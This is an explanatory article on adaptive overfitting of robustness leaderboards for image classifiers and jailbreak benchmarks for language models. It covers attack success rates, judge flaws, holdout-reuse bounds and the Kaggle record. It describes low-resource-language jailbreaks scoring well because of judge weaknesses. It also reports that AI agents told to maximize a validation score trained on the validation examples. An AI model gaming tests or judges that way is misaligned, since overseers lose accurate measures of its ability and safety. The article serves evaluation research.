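# Adaptive overfitting on robustness leaderboards that attackers and defenders can query many times

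## What does it mean to overfit a robustness leaderboard?

A robustness leaderboard publicly ranks AI systems by how well they resist attack, or attacks by how often they succeed. Some cover image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture very slightly. Others cover large language models, which an attacker tries to get to provide help they would normally refuse. A prompt written for that purpose is called a jailbreak. Developers consult the results when deciding what to release, and researchers use them to choose defenses to build on.

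Entrants can usually submit more than once, revising their entries after each score, and all entries are scored on the same test. After enough rounds, nobody can tell from the score alone whether an entry has become stronger or only better suited to this test's particular items, judge and targets. Adaptive overfitting is a rise in score that happens because entrants used earlier scores on the same test data to choose later entries, and that would not appear on fresh data.

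### What the leaderboards measure

The target is the system under attack. A goal is one harmful outcome the attacker has to bring about, such as getting the target to help build a phishing website. Papers also call it a behavior, a scenario or a base prompt. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model.

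*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, has all of these parts. It tested eight language models with publicly available weights on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. The models received each request plainly, then in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques, and a group of language models judged the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the altered ones.

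The usual summary number is the attack success rate, or ASR, and it comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark of automated attacks, define it as the share of attempts that succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the other common version, the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in K tries:

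$$\text{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is the i-th of n goals, $y_{it}$ is the target's response on attempt t, and the judge J returns 1 for a success. An attacker who makes ten attempts on each of ten goals and succeeds exactly once per goal has an ASR of 10% when counted by attempts and 100% when counted by goals.

A leaderboard can also rank models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably, as FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, does for four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). This ranking still depends on ASR, because the accompanying methodology, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal once its ASR passes 75% in at least one area of misuse.

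For image classifiers, the standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is usually impossible to compute exactly, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard with more than 120 evaluated defenses, runs a fixed set of strong attacks and counts the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

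All of these scores come from a finite test, and organizers often withhold some of the data from entrants as a holdout, which they use only for scoring. Kaggle, the largest platform for machine learning competitions, splits the holdout itself into a public and a private part, as Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Contestants submit predictions for the whole unlabeled test set without knowing which items belong to which part. During the competition they see only their score on the public part, and the private part determines the final ranking. Robustness benchmarks use similar splits. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark on which the MLCommons jailbreak test builds, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official one, and HarmBench separates 100 behaviors for development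 from 410 for testing.

### How a test score goes wrong

Write $s(f,z)$ for the score of an entry f on one test item z, with higher being better for whoever submitted it. The test S contains n items from some source D. Two quantities matter:

$$s_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(f,z_i),\qquad s_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[s(f,z)]$$

The leaderboard shows $s_S(f)$. What people want to know is $s_D(f)$, the score to expect on fresh items from the same source. If the entrant settled on f without any information about S, the two agree on average, and textbook statistics give the likely error. The adaptivity gap is the difference:

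$$\text{adaptivity gap}=s_S(f)-s_D(f)$$

A positive gap means the leaderboard score overstates the entry's performance. Papers that use error rates instead of scores sometimes reverse the sign. Sampling error alone can make a single entry's gap positive or negative, but adaptive overfitting increases the gap on average.

As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) stress in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a holdout gives a valid estimate because the entry is independent of the holdout data. When an entrant uses a score to revise an entry, the revised entry is no longer independent of that data.

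Suppose a defense has 100 switches, each controlling how the system handles one narrow kind of attack, and the test contains one attack of each kind. The switches are worthless, because the system withstands half of all attacks of a given kind whichever way its switch is set. The defender submits the default settings and scores about 50%, then flips one switch at a time, resubmits, and keeps each flip that raises the score. After 101 submissions, the system fails a test attack only if both positions of the switch failed, which happens about a quarter of the time. Its leaderboard score is now about 75%, but it still withstands only 50% of fresh attacks, so the adaptivity gap is about 25 points. The defender hasn't cheated and may well believe the improvement is real.

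A defender who writes down 101 random settings in advance and reports the best also gets an inflated score, but it reaches only about 59%, and anyone who knows there were 101 entries can correct for it. Feedback inflates the score further because it lets the defender combine a hundred small lucky gains into one entry. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), in the worst case the error grows exponentially faster with the number of queries when the defender uses feedback than when the entries are fixed in advance.

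Measuring the adaptivity gap properly takes fresh data, which is often expensive. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, use a cheaper measure. They train a pool of models, pick one by its test score and another by its score on separate validation data, and subtract the second model's test accuracy from the first's. The result can't be negative, because no model in the pool has a higher test score than the one picked by test score. It measures the unfair advantage that picking by test score gives over a rival who followed the rules, which is close to the adaptivity gap but not quite the same.

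### Attackers, defenders and what their scores should carry over to

A defender submits systems and learns a robustness score, while an attacker gets much more detailed feedback by submitting attacks and learning whether each one succeeded, often for each goal separately. The attacker may not need the leaderboard to get this feedback. Organizers can hide the goals they will use to score an attack, but if the target is a public model, anyone can practice on it outside the leaderboard.

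*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attacker with stated resources succeeds over a whole distribution of goals, under the true definition of harm. A benchmark approximates the distribution with a finite list of goals and the definition with a judge that makes mistakes. An entry can come to fit that list or that judge.

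Scores for both attacks and defenses should hold up on fresh goals, on fresh runs of the same attack and under another judge. An attack's score should also hold up on other targets, and a defense's score should hold up against attacks that the defender had never seen. A defense should carry over to other targets if the entrant is promoting it as a general method, but it doesn't need to if a company only wants to protect one product.

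Fresh goals are the easiest of these to arrange. Mazeika and colleagues forbid entrants from tuning on their 410 test behaviors or on behaviors with the same meaning.

Fresh runs matter because language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. An attacker who tries many prompts and keeps those that worked once will keep some that succeeded by luck. HarmBench avoids this problem by having target models always produce the most likely next word, and RobustBench avoids it by excluding classifiers with random components. This makes scores repeatable, but they then describe a more predictable system than the one many people use, which is why Nguyen and colleagues object to relying on predictable outputs alone.

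Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three language models, with 50 requests per model, and scored them in three ways. Attacks that translate a request into a little-used language ranked first, succeeding on 96.0% of goals, when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 responses examined from one target, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which explains the difference. These attacks benefited from the judge's flaw without adapting to it, but an entrant who climbs a leaderboard by trial and error will find such flaws without looking for them. Mazeika and colleagues warn of this and recommend a held-out judge as well as held-out goals.

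A judge with a good overall record can still distort a comparison. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR for single attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A defender could move from the worse number to the better one just by changing the style of the system's answers.

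Testing new attacks on the same two publicly available defenses had become customary, and Croce and colleagues thought some attacks might already be overfitted to those defenses.

New attacks are the hardest test for a defense, and probably the most important one. Croce and colleagues worried that defenders would adapt to their standard set of attacks, so they invite outsiders to submit attacks designed against a particular defense and list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. MLCommons keeps its set of attacks secret, but Maple and colleagues point out that a developer could still train a system to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request. Three of the larger models in their test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The researchers do not yet know whether this was real robustness, this kind of pattern-spotting, or an error by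 the judge.

### Why many tries are not automatically an error

Repeated tries can distort the measurement, but they are also part of how real attacks work. A real attacker who gets a refusal will try again, and the attack succeeds even if the target gives in only on the hundredth attempt. A higher success rate after many tries is therefore not in itself a mistake. It measures something different from the single-try rate, and for many purposes something more useful.

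Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without a jailbreak. In their main benchmark, none of the requests succeeded. When they asked for 100 responses to each, the model produced at least one response without a refusal phrase for every request, so the ASR by goals was 100%. Under the stricter judge, it was 50%. Half of the apparent success was therefore an artifact of the refusal-phrase check, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. The other half looks like a real weakness that one response per request would have missed, although picking from 100 responses also gives the stricter judge more chances to err.

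An attack can be tuned to a benchmark's target system, its judge or its list of goals, and not all of these carry over to real use. If the deployed system is the one on the leaderboard, an attack tuned to its quirks is a real threat to it, however badly the attack does on other systems. The judge is not part of a real attack, so nobody can do harm with a text that only fooled the scoring rule. The benchmark's goals don't carry over either, unless the attacker happens to want one of them. An attack that works one time in fifty may be enough for an attacker who needs one success, but a leaderboard that lists it as reliable has misled its readers.

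Repeated submissions are harder to justify for defenders than for attackers. In deployment, attackers choose their attacks after seeing what the defender has built, so defenders have no equivalent of resubmitting until the score rises. Defenders may well find a genuine flaw through the leaderboard, though, and fixing it is an improvement.

### Other problems with similar names

Ordinary overfitting happens when a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on other data. A holdout set detects this as long as nobody uses its results to guide development.

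"Robust overfitting" occurs in adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked inputs to make it more robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point more training makes such classifiers worse against attacks on new images. On the image set CIFAR-10, the error under attack fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4%. This happens without a leaderboard. Adaptive overfitting could occur only if developers used test scores to decide when to stop training, and Rice and colleagues show that developers can decide almost as well using 1,000 images set aside from the training data.

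Test-data contamination occurs when the test items themselves end up in a model's training data. One leaked file is enough to cause it, even if the developer has never seen a score.

Distribution shift means that the new data differ in kind from the old, for instance because the new goals are harder. It is the easiest of these to mistake for adaptive overfitting, since both show up as a lower score on a new test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate them by splitting the drop from an old test S to a new test S′, drawn from a source D′, into three parts. In terms of scores:

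$$s_S-s_{S'}=\underbrace{(s_S-s_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(s_D-s_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(s_{D'}-s_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the same split to a public leaderboard for reading comprehension. Sampling error is small when the new test is large, but the other two parts can't be separated using a single entry. Recht and colleagues therefore compare many entries from different years. If adaptive overfitting explained the difference in scores, later entries, which followed more rounds of tuning, should improve on earlier ones by less on the new test than on the old one.

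## How far can repeated queries inflate a score in the worst case?

The maximum adaptivity gap depends mainly on the number of scores the entrant has seen, k, and the number of test items, n. It also depends on whether the entrant uses early scores to build later entries. If they don't, the gap stays small even after thousands of submissions.

### Entries fixed in advance

Suppose a defender writes down k systems before seeing any score, then submits them all. The test items are independent draws from one source. For any single system, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, caps the chance that the test score misses the true score by more than ε at $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that at least one of the k systems misses by that much is no larger than the k separate chances added together, which mathematicians call the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*,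 a paper about machine learning competitions, apply this to leaderboards. In terms of scores:

$$\Pr\big\{|s_S(f_t)-s_D(f_t)|>\varepsilon\ \text{for some}\ t\le k\big\}\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

A defender who wants to be 95% sure sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the error:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

On a test with 4,000 items, the error bound is 2.1 percentage points for one system and 3.5 points for 400 systems. With k entries and n test items, the error grows only as the square root of log(k)/n. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring method can improve on that rate in general, even when the entrant fixes every entry beforehand.

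### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that uses the scores but requires no skill at the task. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers the organizer chose by flipping coins, so nobody can really do better than 50%. The entrant submits 400 random answer sheets and keeps the ones that scored at least 50%. The final entry answers each question by majority vote among the sheets kept. This is called a boosting attack, after the machine learning term for combining many weak predictors into a stronger one.

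A random sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.79 points here. The sheets that score above 50% beat it by $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ on average, or 0.63 points, so each has about a 50.63% chance of being right on any given question. One such sheet gives almost no advantage, but the entrant has about 200 of them. On a typical question, right votes outnumber wrong votes by about 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the majority is right about 57% of the time.

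The same calculation works for other values of k and n:

$$\frac{\text{average margin}}{\text{spread}}=\frac{k/\sqrt{2\pi n}}{\sqrt{k/2}}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}$$

When the number of submissions k is well below the number of questions n, the inflation is about $0.23\sqrt{k/n}$. With 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the leaderboard shows 57.1%, but the entry still gets 50% of fresh questions right. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves inflation of this order with probability at least two thirds.

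The table compares the two situations on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The middle column gives the 95% error bound for fixed entries, and the last column gives the expected inflation from boosting.

| Submissions | Fixed entries (points) | Boosting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 4,000 | 3.9 | 21.4 |

The formula for fixed entries doesn't cover the majority vote, because the entrant could not have written that sheet down before seeing the scores.

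Boosting is also more efficient than the one-switch-at-a-time method that the defender with 100 switches used. An entrant who changed one answer per submission and kept whatever raised the score would settle about 400 answers in 400 submissions. Half of those would already have been right, so the score would rise by 5 points. With 40 submissions it would rise by half a point, compared with 2.2 points for boosting. Boosting gains more because each random sheet's score gives a little information about all 4,000 answers, and the vote combines that information.

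Organizers often round scores, but this does very little to stop the attack, which still works as long as each published score is within $1/\sqrt n$ of the exact one. In the example, that margin is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole percent wouldn't be enough. When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which would protect only a test with more than ten billion items.

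Making entrants wait between submissions doesn't help either, unless it reduces the total number of scores they see. The entrant could upload all 400 random sheets in a single batch, since only the final entry depends on any score. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows much more generally that attackers can fix every query in advance and still match the best possible inflation up to logarithmic factors.

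### Why more answer options help

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest case for the entrant. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, wanted to know why popular image benchmarks had survived years of heavy use, and found part of the answer in the number of classes. If each item has m equally likely labels, guessing scores 1/m. They prove a ceiling: after k queries, with high probability, no strategy beats guessing by more than a constant times whichever of these is larger:

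$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{mn}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{k\ln n}{n}$$

While k is small, the square root is the larger term, and the number of queries needed for a given inflation grows in proportion to m, the number of classes. Going from two classes to 1,000 multiplies that number by roughly 500. More queries are needed because the scores of random entries vary less when there are more classes. On a test of 50,000 items, a random entry's score has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points with two classes and 0.014 with 1,000, so an entrant gains much less by keeping the entries that happen to score well. The extra queries aren't needed to identify the labels, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one label in a thousand.

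Feldman and colleagues' own efficient attack fell short of this ceiling, but Acharya and Suresh found one that reaches it up to logarithmic factors. With a single query, their entrant answers "1" on every item. If that scores at least 1/m, the entrant submits it again as the final entry, and otherwise answers "2" on every item. With more queries, the entrant splits the test into blocks and applies the same rule to each block separately.

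Feldman and colleagues also attacked a real benchmark, ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 images and 1,000 classes. They started from the predictions of a model with 75.1% accuracy and allowed 5,200 queries. A weighted version of the majority vote, which counts a query more heavily the further its score is from chance, gained 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. Choosing only between the model's top two labels for each of those images raised it to 3.0 points. If the researchers had fixed all 5,200 queries in advance, errors above 1.1 points would have been unlikely.

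A benchmark with 1,000 classes may offer far less protection against score inflation from repeated queries than one would expect from the number of classes. The protection depends on how many items the entrant is unsure about and how many plausible answers each of those items has.

### The same question for robust accuracy

Xu and Liu (2023), in *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification*, extend these results to robust accuracy, which leaderboards for image classifiers try to estimate. Their test has n inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, drawn independently from some distribution, and hidden labels $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each equally likely to be any of m classes. Around every input x lies a small ball U(x) of radius r, containing all the altered versions that an attacker may use. A classifier gets credit for an input only if it labels the whole ball correctly:

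$$\text{Acc}_U(f;S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{f(x')=c_i\ \text{for all}\ x'\in U(x_i)\}$$

The entrant knows the inputs but not the labels, submits k classifiers, learns the exact robust accuracy of each, and then submits a final classifier. When the labels are random, no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 1/m, so any expected score above 1/m is overfitting. Xu and Liu ask how high the final classifier's expected score, $h_U(k,n,m)$, can go.

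A ball contains infinitely many altered inputs, which makes robust accuracy awkward to analyze. Xu and Liu deal with this by using a device called the corrupted hypothesis. For each classifier f, they define a companion that reports f's label only where f is consistent over the entire ball:

$$\kappa_U(f)(x)=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } f(x')=y \text{ for all } x'\in U(x)\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

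If f calls a photograph a cat but calls one altered version a dog, its companion returns ⊥ for that photograph, and ⊥ always counts as wrong. The robust accuracy of f therefore equals the ordinary accuracy of its companion, so Xu and Liu can reuse the proofs for ordinary accuracy.

Their upper bound is a counting argument, which they adapt from Feldman and colleagues. Each robust accuracy score can take only n + 1 values: 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A sequence of k scores can therefore come out in at most $(n+1)^k$ ways. Once the entrant has settled on a strategy, each sequence leads to one final classifier (or one random choice among classifiers), which the entrant could in principle have written down beforehand. For any one of these, a version of the Chernoff bound limits the chance of a lucky score on random labels. Adding up the chances gives

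$$\Pr\Big\{\text{Acc}_U\ge\frac1m+\varepsilon\Big\}\le (n+1)^k\exp\left(-\frac{mn\varepsilon^2}{2+m\varepsilon}\right)$$

The same union bound applies to a defender who adapts, but it must cover many more possible entries. A defender who fixes k entries in advance has k chances to be lucky, while one who adapts has up to $(n+1)^k$. The logarithm in the bound therefore grows from ln k to k ln(n + 1), which is why adaptivity can inflate a score so much in the worst case.

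Solving for ε gives a ceiling with two regimes. For small k,

$$h_U(k,n,m)\le\frac1m+\frac1n+2\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln(n+1)}{nm}}$$

and for large k,

$$h_U(k,n,m)\le\frac1m+\frac1n+\frac{2(k+1)\ln(n+1)}{n}$$

A test the size of the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. If the entrant sees 50 scores, the square-root term is $2\sqrt{51\times 9.21/100{,}000}$, or 13.7 points, so the ceiling is 23.7%.

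At first, quadrupling the number of queries doubles the inflation that the ceiling allows. Later, the ceiling rises in proportion to k. In this example, the two formulas meet at about 108 queries, where the ceiling is 30%. By about 490 queries, the ceiling reaches 100% and no longer limits the inflation. Xu and Liu put the switch at about 54 queries, but the steps of their proof support the second formula only from about 108.

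To show that entrants can really achieve inflation of this kind, Xu and Liu adapt the block attack of Acharya and Suresh. The entrant starts by answering "2" everywhere, changes one block at a time to "1", and watches whether the score falls. The final classifier gives each block whichever of the two labels did better. It also has to be right across entire balls, so it gives every other possible input the label of the nearest test input. For k up to 1 + n/(2m), this guarantees

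$$h_U(k,n,m)\ge\frac{\Phi}{m}+\frac18\sqrt{\frac{\Phi k}{mn}}$$

The factor Φ, between 0 and 1, depends on the distribution of inputs. A ball can cross the border between two test inputs' regions. If those regions have different labels, the classifier is inconsistent over the ball and gets no credit. In the proof, Φ is the share of the distribution whose balls don't cross such borders, minimized over all possible test sets. (The printed definition of Φ gives the share near the borders instead.) Φ falls as n grows, because more test inputs share the same space, and for some distributions the guarantee is useless.

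Robustness doesn't necessarily protect the leaderboard. If the test inputs are all more than two radii apart, the ball around each input stays inside its own region, and the block attack does as well as it would against ordinary accuracy.

For larger k, Xu and Liu concentrate the attack on a small subset of the test. The entrant submits balanced random guesses on the subset and deliberately wrong answers elsewhere. For each item in the subset, the entrant then adds up the scores of the submissions that guessed each label and picks the label with the highest total. The subset grows in proportion to k/log m, so the inflation grows like k/n, again up to logarithms and Φ.

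Bounds that match up to logarithms can still be far apart. With 10,000 images, ten classes, 50 queries and Φ = 1, the lower bound is 10.3% and the upper bound is 23.7%. The lower bound is pessimistic, since a direct calculation puts the block attack at about 11.2% when the inputs are well separated. The most an entrant could gain from those 50 scores is therefore somewhere between 1 and 14 points.

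### How much of this applies to real leaderboards?

A real entrant has training data and a decent model, so they already know the answers to most items, and the remaining items may have only two plausible answers. Suppose the entrant knows the labels of 8,000 of the 10,000 images and must guess between two equally likely labels for each of the other 2,000. Boosting with 400 submissions would gain about 10 points of ordinary accuracy on those 2,000 images, or 2 points on the whole test.

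In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) tried a majority-vote attack on archived results from four real language-model benchmarks. Their entrant built random routers, each of which sent every question to one of two existing models, and combined the promising routers by majority vote. Under the stricter feedback rule, the entrant saw a router's score only when it set a new overall record. Under the richer rule, the entrant saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

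With the richer feedback, the final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95.2% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. With records only, it did so in 48.5%. It did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attack needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, many safety benchmarks publish separate scores for each kind of hazard, which give entrants more information than a single total.

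The worst case also depends on how much information each score reveals. Coarser scores lower the ceiling of Feldman and colleagues. In the CIFAR-sized example, rounding to whole percents would leave 101 possible scores instead of 10,001 and lower the ceiling from 23.7% to 19.8%. Some other scores, such as log loss, reveal more than accuracy does. Log loss penalizes a classifier according to the probability it gave the correct label, and an entrant can choose the probabilities so that different combinations of labels produce different totals. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) shows how to exploit this, and recommends ranking contestants only on examples for which they have never received a score.

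Hiding the test inputs prevents only some of these attacks. The weighted vote of Feldman and colleagues still works, because a random rule can assign a guess to any input, and Acharya and Suresh also extend their results to unknown inputs. But the attack on robust accuracy requires the test inputs, because its classifier labels everything according to the nearest test input.

A worst-case bound also has to allow for an entrant who deliberately games the test. Most entrants don't, but many honest researchers select models using the same data on which they report results. Fregonara and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. On GLUE, a language benchmark, its developers kept only the version with the best validation accuracy and reported results on the same validation data.

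*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests what happens when AI agents do research without trying to game the score. The agents built models for eight tasks, in runs of up to several hundred rounds, and saw only a validation score after each round. Scores on hidden holdout data stayed close to the validation scores throughout. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple. When they compressed a strategy into at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave it to a fresh agent, the new agent matched the original to within 5%, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The ceiling allows for $(n+1)^k$ possible final entries, but there are far fewer if the entries researchers actually end up with all have short descriptions.

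The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the individual validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The researchers changed the instructions and the access together, and for several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

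Entrants on many robustness leaderboards have access to individual test examples. RobustBench, for example, uses the CIFAR-10 test images, which anyone can download with their labels. The theorems don't cover this situation. A dishonest entrant can look up the answers without making any queries. Even honest entrants can compute robust accuracy on their own computers as often as they like, so the number of official submissions may be a small fraction of the real k. Limiting submissions can't fix this, so the leaderboard depends on entrants not training on the test set or tuning to it.

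Leaderboards for language model defenses usually have no labels to guess. The counting argument still works if the organizer draws the goals independently from one source, hides them, and publishes only a total score. Bertran and colleagues give a general version: if the scores can lead to at most M final entries, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

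For 400 hidden goals and ten exact scores, the bound on inflation is about 28 points at 95% confidence, compared with about 9 points for ten defenses fixed in advance. The 28-point bound holds for any strategy, and no evidence suggests that ordinary defenders come close to it. But the bound can't rule out that a 10-point lead after ten rounds of tuning is due to overfitting.

Attackers learn far more from a verdict on each goal than from a total score. One round of verdicts on 400 goals has $2^{400}$ possible outcomes, so the same formula allows a gap of 59 points after a single query, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

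The theorems assume that the labels are random, so a score above chance does not reflect any real ability to predict them. But an attack that is correctly judged successful has really broken the target, even if the attacker's overall success rate poorly predicts success on other goals. However, if the organizer hides the goals and reveals only the overall success rate, the attacker chooses entries using the same kind of feedback as a defender, and the counting argument applies to both.

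## Have public machine learning competitions overfitted their test sets?

Researchers have found very little adaptive overfitting in large public competitions, far less than the worst case allows. Most of the evidence comes from finished Kaggle competitions, which split their test data into a public part and a private part. If contestants overfitted the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

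### The Kaggle record

Roelofs and colleagues analyzed 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They estimated the adaptivity gap as the public score minus the private score. This works only if Kaggle divided each test set at random and contestants did not adapt to the private items. Contestants could have learned something from the unlabeled private items, but Roelofs and colleagues assume this was rare.

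They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by accuracy, and first plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. If overfitting were widespread, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy leveled off. In 33 of the 34 competitions, private accuracy rose almost one for one with public accuracy. The exception was a robot surface detection contest, whose organizers confirmed that the test set was not split into public and private parts purely at random.

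The busiest competition drew 35,247 submissions, but its public test had 249,344 items, which makes overfitting hard. A speech recognition contest gives better evidence because it drew 24,263 submissions on a public test of only 3,171 items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a boosting attack with that many scores would gain about 44 points. No single team had all those scores, so the actual gap should be well below that. Still, the top tenth of entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public test.

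Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10% in each competition and found more varied results. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, where accuracy was around 55%, public accuracy was about one percentage point higher than private accuracy. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private items, chance alone would usually produce a gap of about a quarter of a point, so this looks like mild overfitting.

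In the strictest analysis, Roelofs and colleagues calculated, for every submission, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if its mistakes had fallen at random between the public and private parts of the test set. Without overfitting, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the large competitions, too many of them were small. The departure from an even spread was largest for the top 10% of submissions and smallest for each team's first submission, as one would expect from adaptive overfitting.

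This evidence is weaker than it seems. Many contestants use the same software libraries, so one unlucky split can affect thousands of similar submissions. With almost 200,000 test items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

In 29 of the 34 competitions, the average gap across all submissions was between −2 and +2 points, with about as many negative gaps as positive ones. The other five had larger positive gaps. One was the robot contest, and another had about 4,000 test items that came from only seven people. A third had 90 public items, and the last two had 209 and 100 private items. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as examples of adaptive overfitting, because the gap shrank among the best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have made it largest. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items. The other 86 competitions, which used other metrics,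 looked similar, although error bars could not be computed for them from Kaggle's data.

Bönisch and Losaria (2025) extended the record to 2025 in *Kaggle Chronicles*, a paper written for a Kaggle hackathon. They found that contestants' public and private scores typically differed by 5–10% of the range of public scores. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier, better-sounding one because they counted differences in either direction as positive, so random noise adds to the average instead of canceling out.

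The most extreme cases of apparent overfitting also have other explanations. In a contest on predicting stock prices, the final scores came from trading after the deadline. A brain tumor contest had only about 310 samples, and the scores were barely distinguishable from guessing. In a contest to forecast Walmart sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this raised their public score. Then sales failed to rise in June as they had in earlier years, and some of the public top 100 fell far down the ranking. Those teams had tuned to the leaderboard, but they fell mostly because sales patterns changed between the two test periods, and the multiplier might well have worked on fresh data from the public period.

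### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kaggle competitions last a few months, but researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built new test sets. They made a set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and one of 10,000 for ImageNet, taking images from the original sources and following the original labeling instructions as closely as they could.

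Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Newer models also gained more on the new tests than on the old ones, whereas adaptive overfitting would make them gain less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

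Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They asked online workers which candidate images showed a given object, then built three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how often workers had picked the images. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on the version that best matched the original selection rates, but 2 points higher on the version with the most frequently picked images. All three versions contained correctly labeled images from the same source.

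This study could miss overfitting if tuning on the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount. Newer models would still do better on fresh data, and the drop in their scores could be mistaken for the effect of harder images. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* avoids this problem by using only the original test images. It makes a second estimate of a model's error from slightly altered versions of those images and checks whether this estimate differs from the ordinary test error. The method correctly detected overfitting to ImageNet's training data but found none to the test data, though it could have missed a small effect.

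### Public leaders who fell

The clearest individual case of leaderboard overfitting comes from a 2014 Kaggle contest in which almost 2,000 participants looked for signs of the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) reports that the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score.

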